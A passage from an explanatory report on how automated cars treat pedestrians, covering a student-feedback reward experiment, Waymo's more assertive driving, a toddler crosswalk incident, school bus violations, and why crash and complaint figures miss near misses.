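where $v$ is its speed, $\delta$ its distance from its destination and $\Delta$ how sharply it is turning. Each of the first three terms is at most 1, so the best possible reward is zero. Hitting the pedestrian ended the round with a very large penalty.

1. The student met the car and then rated the safety of its speed, position and steering, each from −3 to +3.
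2. The program sorted each rating into one of five levels. A good rating strengthened the matching term of the reward, and a bad one weakened it.
3. Retraining a car takes too long to do between rounds, so the researchers had trained one in advance for every combination of levels, $5^3=125$ in all. The program picked the matching car for the next round.
4. After ten rounds the student went back to the original car and started again, for a total of 50 rounds.

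Over the first ten rounds, the typical rating rose from −1.33 to −0.66, a statistically significant improvement. Ratings also rose significantly within the second block of ten rounds, but not within the last three blocks. Even at their best, the cars were rated on the unsafe side of the scale. When a researcher secretly drove the car, the typical rating was 1.67.

The improvement may not be due to the feedback, because students were also learning the game during those first ten rounds. A comparison group that received cars at random from the 125 would have shown how much the ratings contributed. The cars were also only partly trained, and many wandered near their destination, so the early gains probably reflect less erratic steering rather than more socially acceptable driving.

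The more basic limit is that, apart from the collision penalty, no term in the reward formula takes the pedestrian into account. Students' ratings could change how much weight the reward gave to speed or smooth steering, but they therefore couldn't teach the car to slow down for someone at the kerb.

The researchers also asked students whether a person or a computer was driving. Opinions about the human-driven cars were split, with some students seeing good driving as a sign of a computer and others as a sign of a person. Telling judges who is driving could therefore raise or lower their ratings, so a fair trial should withhold that information.

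Virtual reality makes the car more convincing than a game seen from above. Suresh and colleagues tested 30 people this way and found that their trust depended on how the car drove and whether it showed a signal light. A headset also lets a tester change one part of the driving and keep the rest the same, which is impossible on a street. But participants know the car can't hurt them, so they may accept a close pass that they wouldn't accept from a real car.

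### Robotaxis become more assertive

The best-documented change in how automated cars drive on real streets is Waymo's. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the company's cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Many human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. By December, Ludwick was describing the aim as "confidently assertive" driving, and told Bindley that the company had needed to drive this way in order to expand in San Francisco.

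A waiting Waymo startled one man Bindley interviewed by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it in a crosswalk. He preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. The usual safety measure, post-encroachment time (PET), would probably not have flagged this as a conflict. If a car waiting 4 m short of a person's path sets off just as he leaves it, and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it reaches the path 2.3 s later, which is above the 1.5 s threshold.

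Waymo's crash figures barely changed after the reports of bolder driving. According to *Automated vehicles*, Waymo claimed 92% fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers in data up to January 2025, before those reports. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* gives the same 92% for data to the end of 2025, and the company's figure to June 2026 is 93%. Most of the miles were driven after the change, so a large increase in injuries should have shown up. The bolder driving was therefore probably about as safe as the earlier driving, but pedestrians had noticed a difference that crash figures don't measure.

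The earlier cars did not always yield to pedestrians, though. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) describes how the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he was trying to use a marked crosswalk. Drivers remembered a car that always let them in, which again suggests that how polite the cars seem depends on whom one asks.

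### A toddler falls in a crosswalk

On a Friday morning at the end of August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) gives two accounts of what happened next. According to the father, a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection as she stumbled. He ran forward with her pushchair to get between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believes she could easily have died. Waymo says that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it.

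Both could be right about the danger as each saw it. A car that has just set off and reached 2 m/s can stop within a metre, even with comfortable braking, so it may never have been close to hitting her. The father had no way of knowing that. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that the car seemed to be showing its signal for yielding to pedestrians, but like most parents with a child on the ground, he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

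This incident would not appear in a collision count, and PET is undefined because the car never reached the girl's path. The car's recordings could settle the disagreement over timing. People could also use them to decide whether the car should have set off at all with a small child still in the road, a question that Waymo's reported reply leaves open. They would need to watch without knowing how the incident ended, since people in the British workshops often assumed that a careful driver would have avoided any incident they heard about.

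### School buses and school crossings

Officials in Texas documented Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times in one school year, sometimes while pupils were getting on or off. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo recalled the software. One Texas school district had already asked the company to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, according to McCarthy (2025) in *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation*. In January 2026, federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child.

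A crash count includes the child who was struck but not the illegal passes that hurt nobody. The rule about school buses exists because children run out from behind them without looking, so a car that illegally passes one without hitting anyone has been lucky. Officials in Texas found these cases because they were checking for them with cameras on the buses, and few crosswalks have similar monitoring.

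### What complaints can measure

For most other encounters, the evidence is what people report. NBC Bay Area surveyed 30 school crossing guards in San Francisco in 2024, and nearly one in four described at least one close call with a Waymo. With so few guards surveyed, the true share could be from about 10% to 40%. But the guards watch the same crossings every day, so they are well placed to compare the automated cars with human drivers. Some thought the automated cars were safer.

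Complaints to the authorities are harder to interpret because we don't know what share of startled pedestrians complain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles received more than 200 complaints about driverless cars in 2023, roughly a quarter of them about Waymo, according to NBC News' *Crossing guards say driverless cars nearly hit them in crosswalks*. Fifty complaints would represent 5,000 startled pedestrians if one in 100 complained, but 250 if one in five did. Children and people who don't know where to complain are probably not counted at all. Waymo told CNN that the incidents in its 2026 investigation were a tiny fraction of millions of rides, but rides are the wrong denominator because many involve no contested crossing.

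Companies could supply better figures because their cars record every encounter, but the state and federal crash databases don't include near misses. A bill in Arizona would have required companies to report them, but it failed. During the federal investigation into school zones, the regulator asked Waymo how many complaints it had received from bystanders and how many times each car had driven through a school zone, which together would give a complaint rate. Both answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.
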